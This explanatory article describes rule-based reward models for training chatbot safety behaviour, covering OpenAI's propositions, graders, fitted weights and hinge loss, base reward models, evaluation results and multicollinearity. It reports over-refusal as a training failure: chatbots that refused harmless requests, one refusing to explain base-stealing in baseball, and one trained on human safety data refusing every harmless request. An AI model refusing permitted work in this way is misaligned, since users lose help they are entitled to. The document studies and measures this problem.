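# Fitted and stated weights in rule-based reward models

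## What a rule-based reward is made of

A rule-based reward model is a scoring function that developers use to train AI language models. It splits the judgement of a response into short yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A second language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of the response, and the reward is a weighted sum of these estimates. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method at OpenAI as a way to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse a request. According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, the company has used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4. The weights determine how much an apology counts relative to an insult, and in OpenAI's method an optimiser chooses them.

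### Reward models and comparisons

A reward model is any function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers need one because nobody can write an ordinary program that checks whether an answer is helpful or tactful. In the training stage called reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to thousands of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually also hold the language model near its starting point, since it can otherwise collapse onto a few responses that happen to score well. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective, here in slightly shortened form:

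$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response that the language model $\pi$ generates, and $r$ is the reward model. KL measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

The standard way to get a reward model is to learn it from comparisons. A comparison records that one response to a prompt ranks above another, and the people who supply such records are raters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that comparisons are often easier to collect than numerical scores, and more reliable. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It makes the chance that response $a$ beats response $b$ depend only on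 the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. To train the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. An optimiser then changes the parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them. Formally it minimises a loss, which *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) writes out in full:

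$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\big]$$

where $y^{+}$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y^{-}$ the one that the rater rejected. Only differences enter either formula. Add five to the score of every response to a prompt and no probability changes, so a score of 3.2 means nothing until there is another score to hold it against.

A reward model learned this way doesn't show the reasons for its scores. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on how to generate scoring criteria, calls it "opaque, black-box". Part of the problem is that the comparisons it learns from record which response won but not why. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that marks on separate criteria determine which of two responses ranks higher, but nobody can work backwards from the ranking alone to the criteria each response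 met. Mu and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment where some raters, ranking replies to users who had written about self-harm, favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Removing such a preference from a learned reward model often means relabelling old comparisons or paying for new ones.

### Propositions, graders and rules

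OpenAI instead broke the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, each small enough to check. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that steals passwords, and the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. Only a criminal would ask." Three propositions from OpenAI's list are true of this reply: it contains a short apology, it states an inability to comply, and it contains judgmental language about the user or the request. OpenAI wants the apology and the refusal but not the judgmental language.

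A language model, called the grader, checks whether the proposition is true of the response. It receives the response with instructions and a few worked examples, and it may answer only yes or no. The reward uses the probability that the grader gives to each answer. If the grader gives 0.72 to yes and 0.08 to no, a simple estimate of the probability that the proposition is true is 0.72 divided by 0.80, or 0.9. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which carries the same information on a scale with no upper or lower limit.

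A rule-based reward asks many small questions because Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate at spotting one trait, such as an apology, than at rating a whole response against a long policy. Accuracy also depends heavily on the grader's size. Compared with the researchers' handwritten labels, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time on average across propositions, and the smallest about 44%, which is worse than a coin toss. The labels covered 518 responses, and the researchers used them to tune the grader's instructions, not to set any weight.

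A rule is a written statement of which combinations of propositions rank above others. For the password request, a reply that apologises and refuses without scolding ranks highest, a refusal that scolds ranks lower, and a reply that contains the program ranks last. For a harmless request, a different rule ranks the helpful answer above a refusal. For example, one model in OpenAI's experiments, trained on human safety comparisons, refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball, and this rule would rank that refusal below an explanation. Both rules specify only the order of the replies. The first, for instance, doesn't specify how much worse a scolding refusal is than one that doesn't scold.

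DeepMind had earlier used written rules to train its dialogue system Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They asked people whether Sparrow had broken the rules, and trained a model on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to predict the answers. The rule part of Sparrow's reward was a plain mean over the rules, so no rule had its own weight.

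### Stated and fitted weights

A feature is any number computed from a prompt and a response that enters the weighted sum. In the password example the features are the grader's three probabilities. The rule-based reward multiplies each feature $\phi_i$ by a weight $w_i$, and OpenAI adds the result to the score of a base reward model, a neural reward model that learned from people's comparisons in the ordinary way:

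$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{base}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The base reward model stays in because some qualities resist being cut into propositions. OpenAI gives the overall coherence of an essay as an example. With invented numbers, the rule-based part for the scolding refusal might look like this:

| Proposition | Grader's probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | 0.95 | +1 | 0.95 |
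| States an inability to comply | 0.98 | +2 | 1.96 |
| Contains judgmental language | 0.90 | −2 | −1.80 |
| Sum | | | 1.11 |

Delete "Only a criminal would ask", let the probability of judgmental language fall to 0.05, and the sum rises to 2.81.

The weights in the table are stated weights, meaning that a person decided how much each proposition should count and wrote down the number. A language model can also set stated weights. They are common in work on rubrics, which are lists of separately scored criteria for judging a response, often one list per prompt. In the schemes that *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers, either the rubric gives each criterion's weight directly, or a fixed table converts the criterion's type, hard or soft, into a number. *MetaRubric* (2026) sorts criteria into four classes, in order of increasing base weight: nice-to-have,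 should-have, must-have, and contraindication.

Anyone can read a fitted weight, but nobody has to decide what it should be. Somebody supplies rankings, and an optimiser looks for the weights under which the reward reproduces them. Suppose the rankings place a clean refusal above a scolding one, but the base reward model gives them 0.2 and 1.5, perhaps because longer replies tend to score well with it. The two replies differ only in the probability of judgmental language, which is 0.85 higher for the scolding reply. A weight of −1 on that proposition reduces the scolding reply's 1.3 lead by 0.85, which leaves the order wrong, while a weight of −2 reduces it by 1.70, which corrects the order. Any weight below about −1.53 would work for this pair. The final weight depends on all the other comparisons and on the exact loss that the optimiser minimises.

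Some schemes fit neither category, and others combine both. Fan and colleagues mention weights that developers derive from correlations among the criteria, which involves neither a written number nor a ranking, and weights that adapt during training. *MetaRubric* adapts its weights by multiplying each base weight by a factor that shifts emphasis towards the groups of criteria that the language model keeps failing, so a stated weight moves away from its written value.

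### What a fit can use as its target

Preference aggregation means turning several people's differing preferences into one ranking or score. An election does this by a published procedure, while a reward model trained on many raters' comparisons does it without an explicit rule that people can inspect. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) object in *From Constitutions to Control* that such methods collapse many considerations into aggregate judgements and so obscure what drives the reward.

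The propositions in a rule-based reward settle only what it measures, such as whether a reply contains an apology, which is close to a plain matter of fact. The weights determine how much an apology counts relative to an insult. Fitted weights are derived from rankings, so the reward also depends on who or what produced those rankings. Explicit rules might seem to avoid this dependence, because a rule that ranks polite refusals above scolding ones reads like a specification rather than a summary of people's preferences. OpenAI invites this reading by contrasting its "clear, simple, and step-by-step rules" with human feedback.

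The comparisons used to fit the weights can come from written rules. OpenAI ranked synthetic responses by such rules, then used an optimiser to fit the weights to the resulting comparisons. OpenAI's summary describes the fitting data as "a small dataset" of prompts with desired and undesired responses, which readers could easily mistake for a record of people's choices. The paper by Mu and colleagues is clearer, because it lists this dataset as not human.

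The rankings used to fit the weights can also come from an AI judge. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three openly available language models each scored candidate responses on those items and also ranked the same responses using the constitution as a guide. The fitted weights are the ones that make the item scores best predict the model's own rankings.

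A single person can also do the ranking, such as a physician who picks the better reply to a patient in each of two hundred pairs. The weights then summarize only that person's trade-offs. The physician may well be inconsistent from one day to the next, and the fit will average out those inconsistencies.

Finally, the developer can pool comparisons from many people before fitting. If one rater ranks a brief refusal above a refusal with an explanation and another ranks them the other way round, no set of weights reproduces both rankings, so the optimiser has to resolve the disagreement somehow. This is the only case in which the fit itself aggregates preferences. Human comparisons can also shape weights less directly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to write weighted rubrics for supportive conversations and rewards it when a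 rubric scores the response people preferred above the alternative, so the model states the weights itself but learns how to do so from human preferences.

Weights fitted to the other targets may still reflect judgments that were aggregated earlier. Mu and colleagues assume that "a process of deliberation has occurred between relevant stakeholders" before the policies behind the rules exist, and they leave the design of those policies outside their paper's scope. If the stakeholders disagreed, the rules reflect only the outcome. An AI judge may have learned what a good answer looks like partly from raters' comparisons, and several people may have argued over the constitution it consults. Even the lone physician may be applying a guideline that a committee wrote. OpenAI's method also includes a base reward model, whose score is learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. The weights are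 fitted so that the total reward, which includes this score, ranks responses correctly.

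## What OpenAI's weights are fitted to

### The policies and the features

Mu and colleagues began with two written policies. The content policy sorts users' requests into four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and divides each area into categories. The behaviour policy assigns one of three response types to each category. In a hard refusal, the chatbot apologises briefly, says it can't help, and adds nothing else. In a soft refusal, which is for users who want to harm themselves, the chatbot acknowledges how the user feels and encourages them to seek help, but doesn't describe any method. The third type is to comply by answering as helpfully as possible.

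Several categories exist to stop the chatbot from refusing too much. It should give a hard refusal to a request for malware but answer a request to summarize a historical crime. It should give a soft refusal to a user who writes that they want to end their life, but it should write a story whose main character dies by suicide if a user asks for one. The researchers wrote this content policy as an example and note that it doesn't reflect any real one, so the weights in their experiments are probably not used in any released product.

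The researchers derived 21 propositions from the policies. Each response type uses only some of them: 15 for hard refusals, 18 for soft refusals and 13 for compliance. The same proposition can count in favour of one type of response and against another. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, whereas a hard refusal shouldn't. When the chatbot should comply, the policy doesn't specify whether such encouragement is good or bad, but the proposition's probability still enters the weighted sum.

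Five more features describe the response as a whole. Mu and colleagues call them classes:

- An ideal response has the traits that the policy asks for and no others.
- A response of minimum acceptable style does the right thing with some flaws of style.
- An unacceptable response does the wrong thing, but makes sense and contains nothing unsafe.
- An illogical response doesn't follow from the conversation.
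- A disallowed response contains unsafe content.

To estimate how likely a response is to belong to a class, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the propositions relevant to that class, then rescaled the five classes' products to add up to one. Suppose the products for a scolding refusal are 0.02 for ideal, 0.06 for minimum acceptable style, 0.30 for unacceptable, and 0.01 for each of the other two classes. They add up to 0.40, so the probability of "unacceptable" is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75, and the probability of "ideal" is 0.05.

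Counting the classes, hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals 23 and compliance 18. Because the features differ, each response type in effect has its own weights.

### Comparisons that the rules ranked

The fit needs responses in a known order. Mu and colleagues started from about 6,700 conversations that end with a user's request, and set 880 of them aside for testing. An automatic system, built around a model that detects unsafe content, sorted the requests by the type of response each called for. That type determines which rule ranks the responses, so a sorting mistake can put them in the wrong order. People who sorted the same requests agreed with the system on 96% of those it had marked for a soft refusal, 90% for a hard refusal, and 85% for compliance. So for roughly one in seven requests marked for compliance, the rules ranked a helpful answer first where people had wanted a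 refusal.

The researchers specified four responses to each request. For a request the chatbot should refuse outright, they might specify one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (such as a scolding tone or an illogical remark), and one response that contains the unsafe content. A language model trained only to be helpful wrote all four. Automatic filters checked each response for the intended traits, and the model generated a new one if any were missing.

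The ranking of the four responses comes from the written rules, not from people comparing them in pairs. The ideal refusal comes first, the two faulty refusals tie, and the unsafe response comes last. That makes five comparisons, since the ideal refusal ranks above each of the other three and each faulty refusal ranks above the unsafe response.

OpenAI therefore did not fit its weights to human labels, although this is commonly claimed. The mistake probably comes from confusing these comparisons with the small set of human labels that the researchers used to tune the graders. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), the repository that accompanies the paper, describes the human data as material for tuning the graders' instructions and measuring the graders' accuracy, and the example data for fitting weights as synthetic. Anyone can run the fitting code on those examples,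 but Mu and colleagues withheld the code for training the chatbot and, for confidentiality, some of what an exact replication would need.

The experiments involved four sets of labelled data:

| Data | Source of the labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold set (518 responses) | The researchers, who marked propositions true or false | Tuning the graders' instructions |
| Weight-fitting comparisons (about 6,700 requests, four responses each) | The written rules | Fitting the weights |
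| Helpfulness comparisons | Raters | Training the base reward model |
| Human safety data (the same requests, four responses each) | Raters, who scored each response from 1 to 7 | Training a rival chatbot for comparison |

### What the human labels were for

A language model also wrote the responses in the Gold set, and the researchers only marked which propositions were true of each one. These labels can't determine the weights, because they record whether a response contains an apology, for example, but not how much an apology should count.

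For each proposition, a researcher ran the grader over the Gold set, looked at its mistakes, revised its instructions and ran it again, often several times. The largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy. It did best on threats (99.6%) and insults (99.2%), and worst (82.9%) on whether a response "fully complies", meaning that it answers the request completely and accurately. This makes sense, because an insult is usually visible in the text, while checking whether an answer is complete and accurate requires knowing the answer. All these figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same set that they had used for tuning.

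The graders also helped to build the data for fitting the weights. They were among the filters that checked whether a refusal meant to scold actually did. If a grader didn't detect the scolding, the system discarded the response and generated another. This removed badly written examples, but also good ones that the grader had misclassified. The remaining responses are therefore easy for the graders to classify, which is likely to make the fitted reward look more accurate than it would be on unfiltered responses.

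### How the fit works

To make the total reward follow the order that the rules require, Mu and colleagues minimised a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\,\in\, D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons and $y_a$ is the response that ranks above $y_b$. A comparison adds nothing to the loss if $y_a$ scores at least one point higher than $y_b$. Otherwise, its loss is the amount by which $y_a$'s lead falls short of one point.

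Take the earlier example of a clean refusal and a scolding one. The base reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.5, and the grader's probabilities of judgmental language are 0.05 and 0.90. If the other features are equal, the weight on judgmental language has these effects:

| Weight | Lead of the clean refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.30 | 2.30 |
| −1 | −0.45 | 1.45 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| −3 | 1.25 | 0 |

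A weight of −2 already ranks the clean refusal first, but by less than one point, so the optimiser keeps lowering the weight. The loss for this pair reaches zero at about −2.71, and lowering the weight further doesn't reduce it. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, always falls a little as the lead grows.

The rules give only an order, so the researchers chose the one-point margin. It is the same for every comparison, however serious the fault. An ideal refusal must score at least one point above a scolding one, which must score at least one point above a response containing malware. If the fit meets both requirements, the ideal refusal scores at least two points above the malware response. The distance between the best and worst responses therefore depends partly on how many ranks the rules place between them.

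To find the weights, the researchers ran the optimiser Adam, which changes each weight in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. They used a learning rate (which sets the step size) of 0.01 and ran 1,000 steps, by which time the loss had stopped falling. The fit takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. They applied a weight decay of 0.05, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if that lowers the loss on the comparisons enough to offset the shrinking. They picked the strongest decay that didn't increase errors on the test requests. OpenAI says it wants the reward to be just strong enough to enforce the safety preferences, so that the base reward model can still influence things like writing style.

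Before training a chatbot, the researchers checked the fitted reward on the test requests. They counted how often a worse response scored above the ideal one, as a share of all comparisons that involved an ideal response. The result depended heavily on the grader:

| Response type | Errors with the smallest grader | Errors with the largest grader |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Soft refusal | 23.2% | 0.5% |
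| Comply | 32.7% | 1.5% |

These figures measure how well the reward reproduces the written rules. They would be just as low if the rules were bad, provided the graders could apply them. They also leave out comparisons between two faulty responses, so a reward could rank a response containing malware above a scolding refusal without raising them.

The researchers used all their training requests for the fit but found that far fewer were enough for a low error rate, about 300 per response type with four responses each. This is plausible for a model with only about 20 weights, far fewer than the number of parameters in a neural reward model. OpenAI could therefore have fitted the weights to people's rankings of about 3,600 responses, though it might have needed more because people's rankings, unlike those from a written rule, contain disagreements and mistakes. Mu and colleagues chose rules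 over raters less to save data than to get a reward that follows a detailed policy and that developers can update when the policy changes.

### Where human judgment still enters

People influence the fitted weights even though none of them ranked the responses in the weight-fitting data. Those who write the policies have the most direct influence, because their rules determine which response wins every comparison. OpenAI's safety and policy teams create these rules, according to VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*. Lilian Weng, a co-author of the paper, told VentureBeat that the teams spend a lot of time discussing the nuances of a policy and "by the end, the policy may have already evolved". The fitted weights may therefore reflect where a discussion stood on a particular day. If the teams later decide that a refusal may mention the law, someone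 has to change the rule and run the fit again.

The researchers made many smaller decisions when they turned the policies into propositions, labelled the Gold set, rewrote the graders' instructions, and chose the margin and the weight decay. Their plan also allowed them to add features or replace the weighted sum with a more complicated formula if the fitted reward ranked the test responses badly. Their judgment about whether a sentence counts as "judgmental" affects the weights too, because a grader with different instructions would produce different probabilities and the optimiser would fit different weights to them.

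The grader's own training also affects its answers where its instructions leave room for interpretation. It is a language model trained first on a large body of text, mostly written by people, and then fine-tuned by OpenAI on a much smaller set of examples of helpful conversations, without safety training. The researchers chose it because it was more precise at identifying unsafe content. Mu and colleagues warn that moving feedback from people to language models could amplify the models' existing biases. They recommend measuring those biases and combining the method with human data.

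Finally, the base reward model contributes its raters' preferences about helpfulness, collected on requests that included nothing unsafe. In these experiments OpenAI's method replaced only the human feedback on safety, although The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* describes it as intended to replace the collection of human feedback. On requests that called for a hard refusal, the base reward model alone didn't separate ideal refusals from scolding or unsafe responses. The fitted weights had to create that separation, so their size depends on which responses the base reward model already favoured. When the researchers trained a chatbot without the base reward model's score on the safety-related requests, it refused harmless requests slightly more often. The raters' preferences therefore seem to counteract some of the caution that comes from the rules.

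Gaebler and colleagues fitted their weights to language models' own rankings instead of written rules. To check the result, they compared their fitted rewards with established neural reward models. On a test of helpfulness and harmfulness, the rewards from two of their three language models agreed with the neural reward models about as often as the neural reward models agreed with one another. The third agreed less often, and agreement was lower on the other tests. OpenAI instead checked whether the reward on its test requests follows an order that people had written down in advance.

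### How the trained chatbots behaved

Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human safety data, for which raters collected four responses to each request and scored them from 1 to 7. The raters had been labelling similar requests for months and had detailed guidelines, which gave a perfect refusal of an unsafe request a 7 and unsafe content a 1. The third version used the rule-based reward, and it also learned to imitate the ideal responses from the synthetic data before reinforcement learning.

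Members of the research team then judged the three chatbots' responses without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. They labeled 283 of the requests as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a hard refusal.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
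| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, an average that falls closer to the lower figure. The chatbot trained with the rule-based reward scores clearly higher than the one trained on human safety data, because the latter refused so many harmless requests. It leads the chatbot trained without any safety data by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points.

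A larger set of unsafe requests shows the benefit more clearly. The researchers took 790 of them from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's own graders rated 69% of responses free of unsafe content when the chatbot was trained with helpfulness data only, 96% with the rule-based reward, and almost 100% with human safety data. Since similar graders had supplied the training reward, the researchers also used Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier. It gave 86%, 95% and 99%, so the order is the same but the advantage over the helpfulness-only chatbot is smaller.

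Human safety data therefore produced the safest chatbot in all of these tests, while the rule-based reward produced a better balance by the F1 score, which weights safety and helpfulness equally. Based on the WildChat results, a developer who considered one unsafe response as bad as ten needless refusals would prefer the chatbot with human safety data, but might not if most requests were harmless. The evaluators knew the policies well and judged by them, so the results show how closely each chatbot followed OpenAI's example policies, not which one the public would prefer.

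Mu and colleagues also tested whether a small amount of human safety data would do as well. They trained another chatbot on 518 rater-scored responses, the same number as in the Gold set, and it did slightly worse than the full human-data version on both safety and needless refusals. They describe this as a rough estimate, partly because different people labelled the two sets. They also used the Gold set only to help adjust the graders' instructions, but used the scored responses to teach a neural reward model where to draw the line between answering and refusing, so the comparison is also between two uses of labels.

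The researchers also had to repair the full human safety data. The first chatbot trained on it refused every harmless request in their evaluation, and so got a perfect safety score. They traced the problem to the examples the raters had collected. The instructions called for varied responses but didn't specify how many harmless requests should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third did. As a result, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. Although the safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons, the model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, so refusing everything barely lowered the chatbot's reward.

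To fix the problem, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals and used them to replace one of the less-than-ideal responses to each harmless request. The human-data results in the table come from this repaired version. Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards avoid this failure because they directly penalise any needless refusal the chatbot produces in training.

That argument is fair, but the failure came from missing examples, not from bad judgment by the raters, who may have scored every response correctly. A rule-based reward could have a similar gap if the synthetic responses to harmless requests included no refusals, since little in the data would then make the weight on refusing negative. But the researchers choose which four kinds of response go into each set. They can also find such a gap by checking the fitted reward on test requests, then refit the weights in minutes. In the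 run with human data, they discovered the problem only after training a chatbot.

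## What a fitted weight does and does not mean

A fitted weight is the amount by which the reward has to change, per unit of the grader's probability, for the total reward to follow the required order. That amount depends on how the base reward model already scores the responses, how much the grader's probabilities vary, and which other features are in the sum. Fitted weights of −4 on disallowed content and −1.5 on judgmental language therefore don't mean that the developer considers the first nearly three times as bad as the second, although stated weights can record such an opinion.

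### The same rules with different base models

Suppose the rules rank three replies to a request for malware, with an ideal refusal first, a judgmental refusal second, and a reply that contains the malware last. The two features are judgmental language and disallowed content, and each is either 0 or 1 because the grader is certain about both. As in OpenAI's hinge loss, each reply has to score at least one point above the next. The example uses the smallest weights that achieve this, which is roughly what weight decay does.

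Suppose the base reward model scores the three replies 0, 0.5 and 2. These scores are plausible for a model trained only on raters' judgments of helpfulness, since the user asked for the malware. The judgmental refusal must fall from 0.5 to −1, which takes a weight of −1.5. The malware must fall from 2 to −2, which takes a weight of −4.

Suppose a different base model scores them 0, −0.5 and −3, perhaps because its raters also ranked replies to unsafe requests. The judgmental refusal then only has to fall by 0.5. The malware is already far enough below that refusal, so the smallest weight needed on disallowed content is zero.

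| Base model's scores (ideal, judgmental, disallowed) | Weight on judgmental | Weight on disallowed | Total rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 2 | −1.5 | −4 | 0, −1, −2 |
| 0, −0.5, −3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0, −1, −3 |
| No base model | −1 | −2 | 0, −1, −2 |

The rules are the same in every row. In the second row the weight on disallowed content is zero, but the malware response scores three points below the ideal refusal, a larger gap than in the first row, where the weight is −4. Someone who saw only the weights would expect the opposite. As OpenAI intends, the fit corrects what the base model learned from earlier raters only where they taught it the wrong thing.

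It also means a developer can't move weights from one base model to another. With the second row's weights, the first base model would give total rewards of 0, 0 and 2, so the malware would rank highest. Removing the second base model after the fit would leave rewards of 0, −0.5 and 0, so the malware would tie with the ideal refusal.

Mu and colleagues imply that a developer should refit the weights for each base model, because they list the reward model "that will be used during RL training" among the things the fit requires. The example data OpenAI published with its fitting code accordingly include reward-model scores. But the paper doesn't explicitly say that developers should refit the weights, or whether the researchers did so when they switched base models in their experiments.

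### What happened when OpenAI changed the base model

Those experiments used medium-size chatbots, which took about 0.5% of the computing effort of the largest ones. Mu and colleagues trained them with three base reward models. The first had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, the second also from the human safety data, and the third from older safety data that no longer matched the policy. In one further run, they dropped the base model's score on safety-related requests and kept it on all others. The F1 scores again combine safety with willingness to answer harmless requests:

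| What the base model learned from | F1 with the base model alone | F1 with the rule-based reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 89.9 | 94.1 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 85.7 | 93.9 |
| Helpfulness and outdated safety data | 87.7 | 94.2 |
| No base model on safety-related requests | not applicable | 92.7 |

Used alone, the three base models produce chatbots whose scores differ by up to 4.2 points. With the rule-based reward, the gap is 0.3 points, well within the standard error of 0.8 points on each score. The worst base model gains the most. The researchers report that the rule-based reward cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points for the base model with human safety data and by 10 for the one with outdated data. One would expect this if the fitted weights cancel preferences that the base model learned from its raters.

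The two base models with safety data provide better evidence. In each of those rows, both chatbots learned from the same examples and practised on the same requests, so only the reward differs. In the first row, the chatbot with the rule-based reward had also learned to imitate the synthetic ideal responses and had practised on safety-related requests. A chatbot with both kinds of training but no rule-based reward reached 92.3, so the reward may account for only 1.8 of the 4.2 points, which could be chance. The reward had a much clearer effect on style. When requests called for a hard refusal, 77% of replies from the chatbot with the rule-based reward were in the ideal style, compared with none from the chatbot that had the same training without it.

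We can't tell from the runs whether the weights cancel the base model's preferences or overpower them. A large enough rule-based reward would give similar results with any base model. This is a real possibility, because the score in the last row, 92.7, is only 1.4 points below the score with the helpfulness base model, and the standard errors are 0.9 and 0.8. Comparing the fitted weights could help distinguish the two explanations. If the fit corrects each base model separately, the weights that discourage needless refusals should be larger for the base model with human safety data, which favoured such refusals. The paper doesn't include any fitted weights, so readers can't check this from the published results.

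F1 also does not show some of the base model's remaining influence. With the rule-based reward, the share of ideal-style replies to requests that called for a hard refusal was 77% for the helpfulness base model, 84% for the one with human safety data and 75% for the one with outdated data. The raters who produced the human safety data rewarded well-written refusals, and some of that preference seems to have remained.

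### A weight depends on its feature's range

Even with a fixed base model, the size of a weight depends on how decisively the grader answers. If two responses $a$ and $b$ differ in feature $i$, that feature moves their rewards apart by

$$w_i\,\big(\phi_i(a) - \phi_i(b)\big)$$

In the earlier example of a clean refusal and a scolding one, the grader's probabilities of judgmental language were 0.05 and 0.90. A weight of −2 therefore lowered the scolding reply's reward by 1.70 relative to the clean one. A less confident grader might give the same two replies 0.30 and 0.55. The weight would then have to be −6.8 to produce the same 1.70 difference, more than three times as large even though the scolding is no worse.

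Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the grader's average score for responses that actually satisfy the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. The influence of criterion $k$ on the reward is its weight times its gain, $w_k\Delta_k$, not $w_k$ alone. They measured the gains of Mistral-7B, a small openly available language model, on a dataset that includes the correct answer for every criterion. On the probability scale, where a perfect grader would have a gain of 1 on every criterion, the gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Criteria with equal weights therefore differed widely in their influence on the reward.

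Rescaling every criterion so that all the gains are equal would make the weights comparable, but when Fan and colleagues tried this, using the correct answers to compute the gains, the rankings got worse. The share of response groups that Mistral-7B's probabilities ranked entirely correctly fell from 74.6% to 71.7%. Rescaling divides a criterion's score by its gain, so when the gain is small, the grader's errors on that criterion grow along with the signal.

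Unequal gains help when the better of two responses satisfies the criteria with large gains, and hurt when the worse one does. With the grader's scores on the logarithmic scale, 99.0% of pairs came out in the right order in the first case and 86.4% in the second. So $w_k\Delta_k$ is a better description of how much a criterion counts than the weight alone, but making it equal across criteria doesn't make the reward better.

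The optimiser can compensate for a narrow range with a larger weight, as in the example of the hesitant grader. Weight decay works against this because it shrinks weights in proportion to their size, regardless of their effect. At each step, it shrinks a weight of −6.8 by 3.4 times as much as a weight of −2. Propositions that are hard for the grader to judge will therefore tend to lose influence. That may be sensible, since their probabilities are less reliable, but it does not reflect how much anyone cares about them.

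In the extreme case, a feature doesn't vary at all in the data. Gaebler and colleagues found that many of the 329 items in their rubric describe behaviour that rarely or never arises in their experiments, so the data contain little information about the right weights for those items. For instance, if no synthetic refusal in OpenAI's data contained a threat, the weight on threatening language would stay close to zero, however bad a threat would be.

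### Different weights can fit equally well

OpenAI's features overlap. The five class probabilities are products of proposition probabilities, so much of the same information enters the weighted sum twice.

Disallowed content is the simplest case, because the proposition "contains disallowed content" largely determines the probability of the disallowed class. If the grader is certain, both features are 1 for a response with malware and 0 for a clean one. The fit then determines only the sum of their weights. If that sum has to be −4, all of these are equally good on the data:

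| Weight on the proposition | Weight on the class | Sum | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 | 16 |
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
| −2 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| +2 | −6 | −4 | 40 |

In the last row, the weight on the proposition has the wrong sign, although the reward still penalises malware as much as in the other rows. Weight decay favours the third row, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest for an even split. The weight on the proposition would then be −2 when the penalty is −4, only because a second feature measures nearly the same thing. Real graders are never quite certain, and the class probability also depends on other propositions, so some splits do fit the data slightly better than others.

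The class weights have a further ambiguity that more data cannot remove. The five class probabilities always add up to one, so adding the same number to all five weights adds that number to the reward of every response. This changes no comparison, because the hinge loss, like the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on differences between scores. Weights of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −3, in order from ideal to disallowed, are therefore equivalent to 5, 4, 3, 3 and 0, even though disallowed content seems to be heavily penalised in the first list and ignored in the second. Weight decay again favours the smaller numbers.

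Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied how it affects what people can learn from the weights. One of their datasets has 81 features for about 21,000 superconducting materials. Many of the features are near-duplicates, such as the mean and the weighted mean of the same physical quantity. In such data, weights can fluctuate from one sample to the next, and similar features can get large weights with opposite signs.

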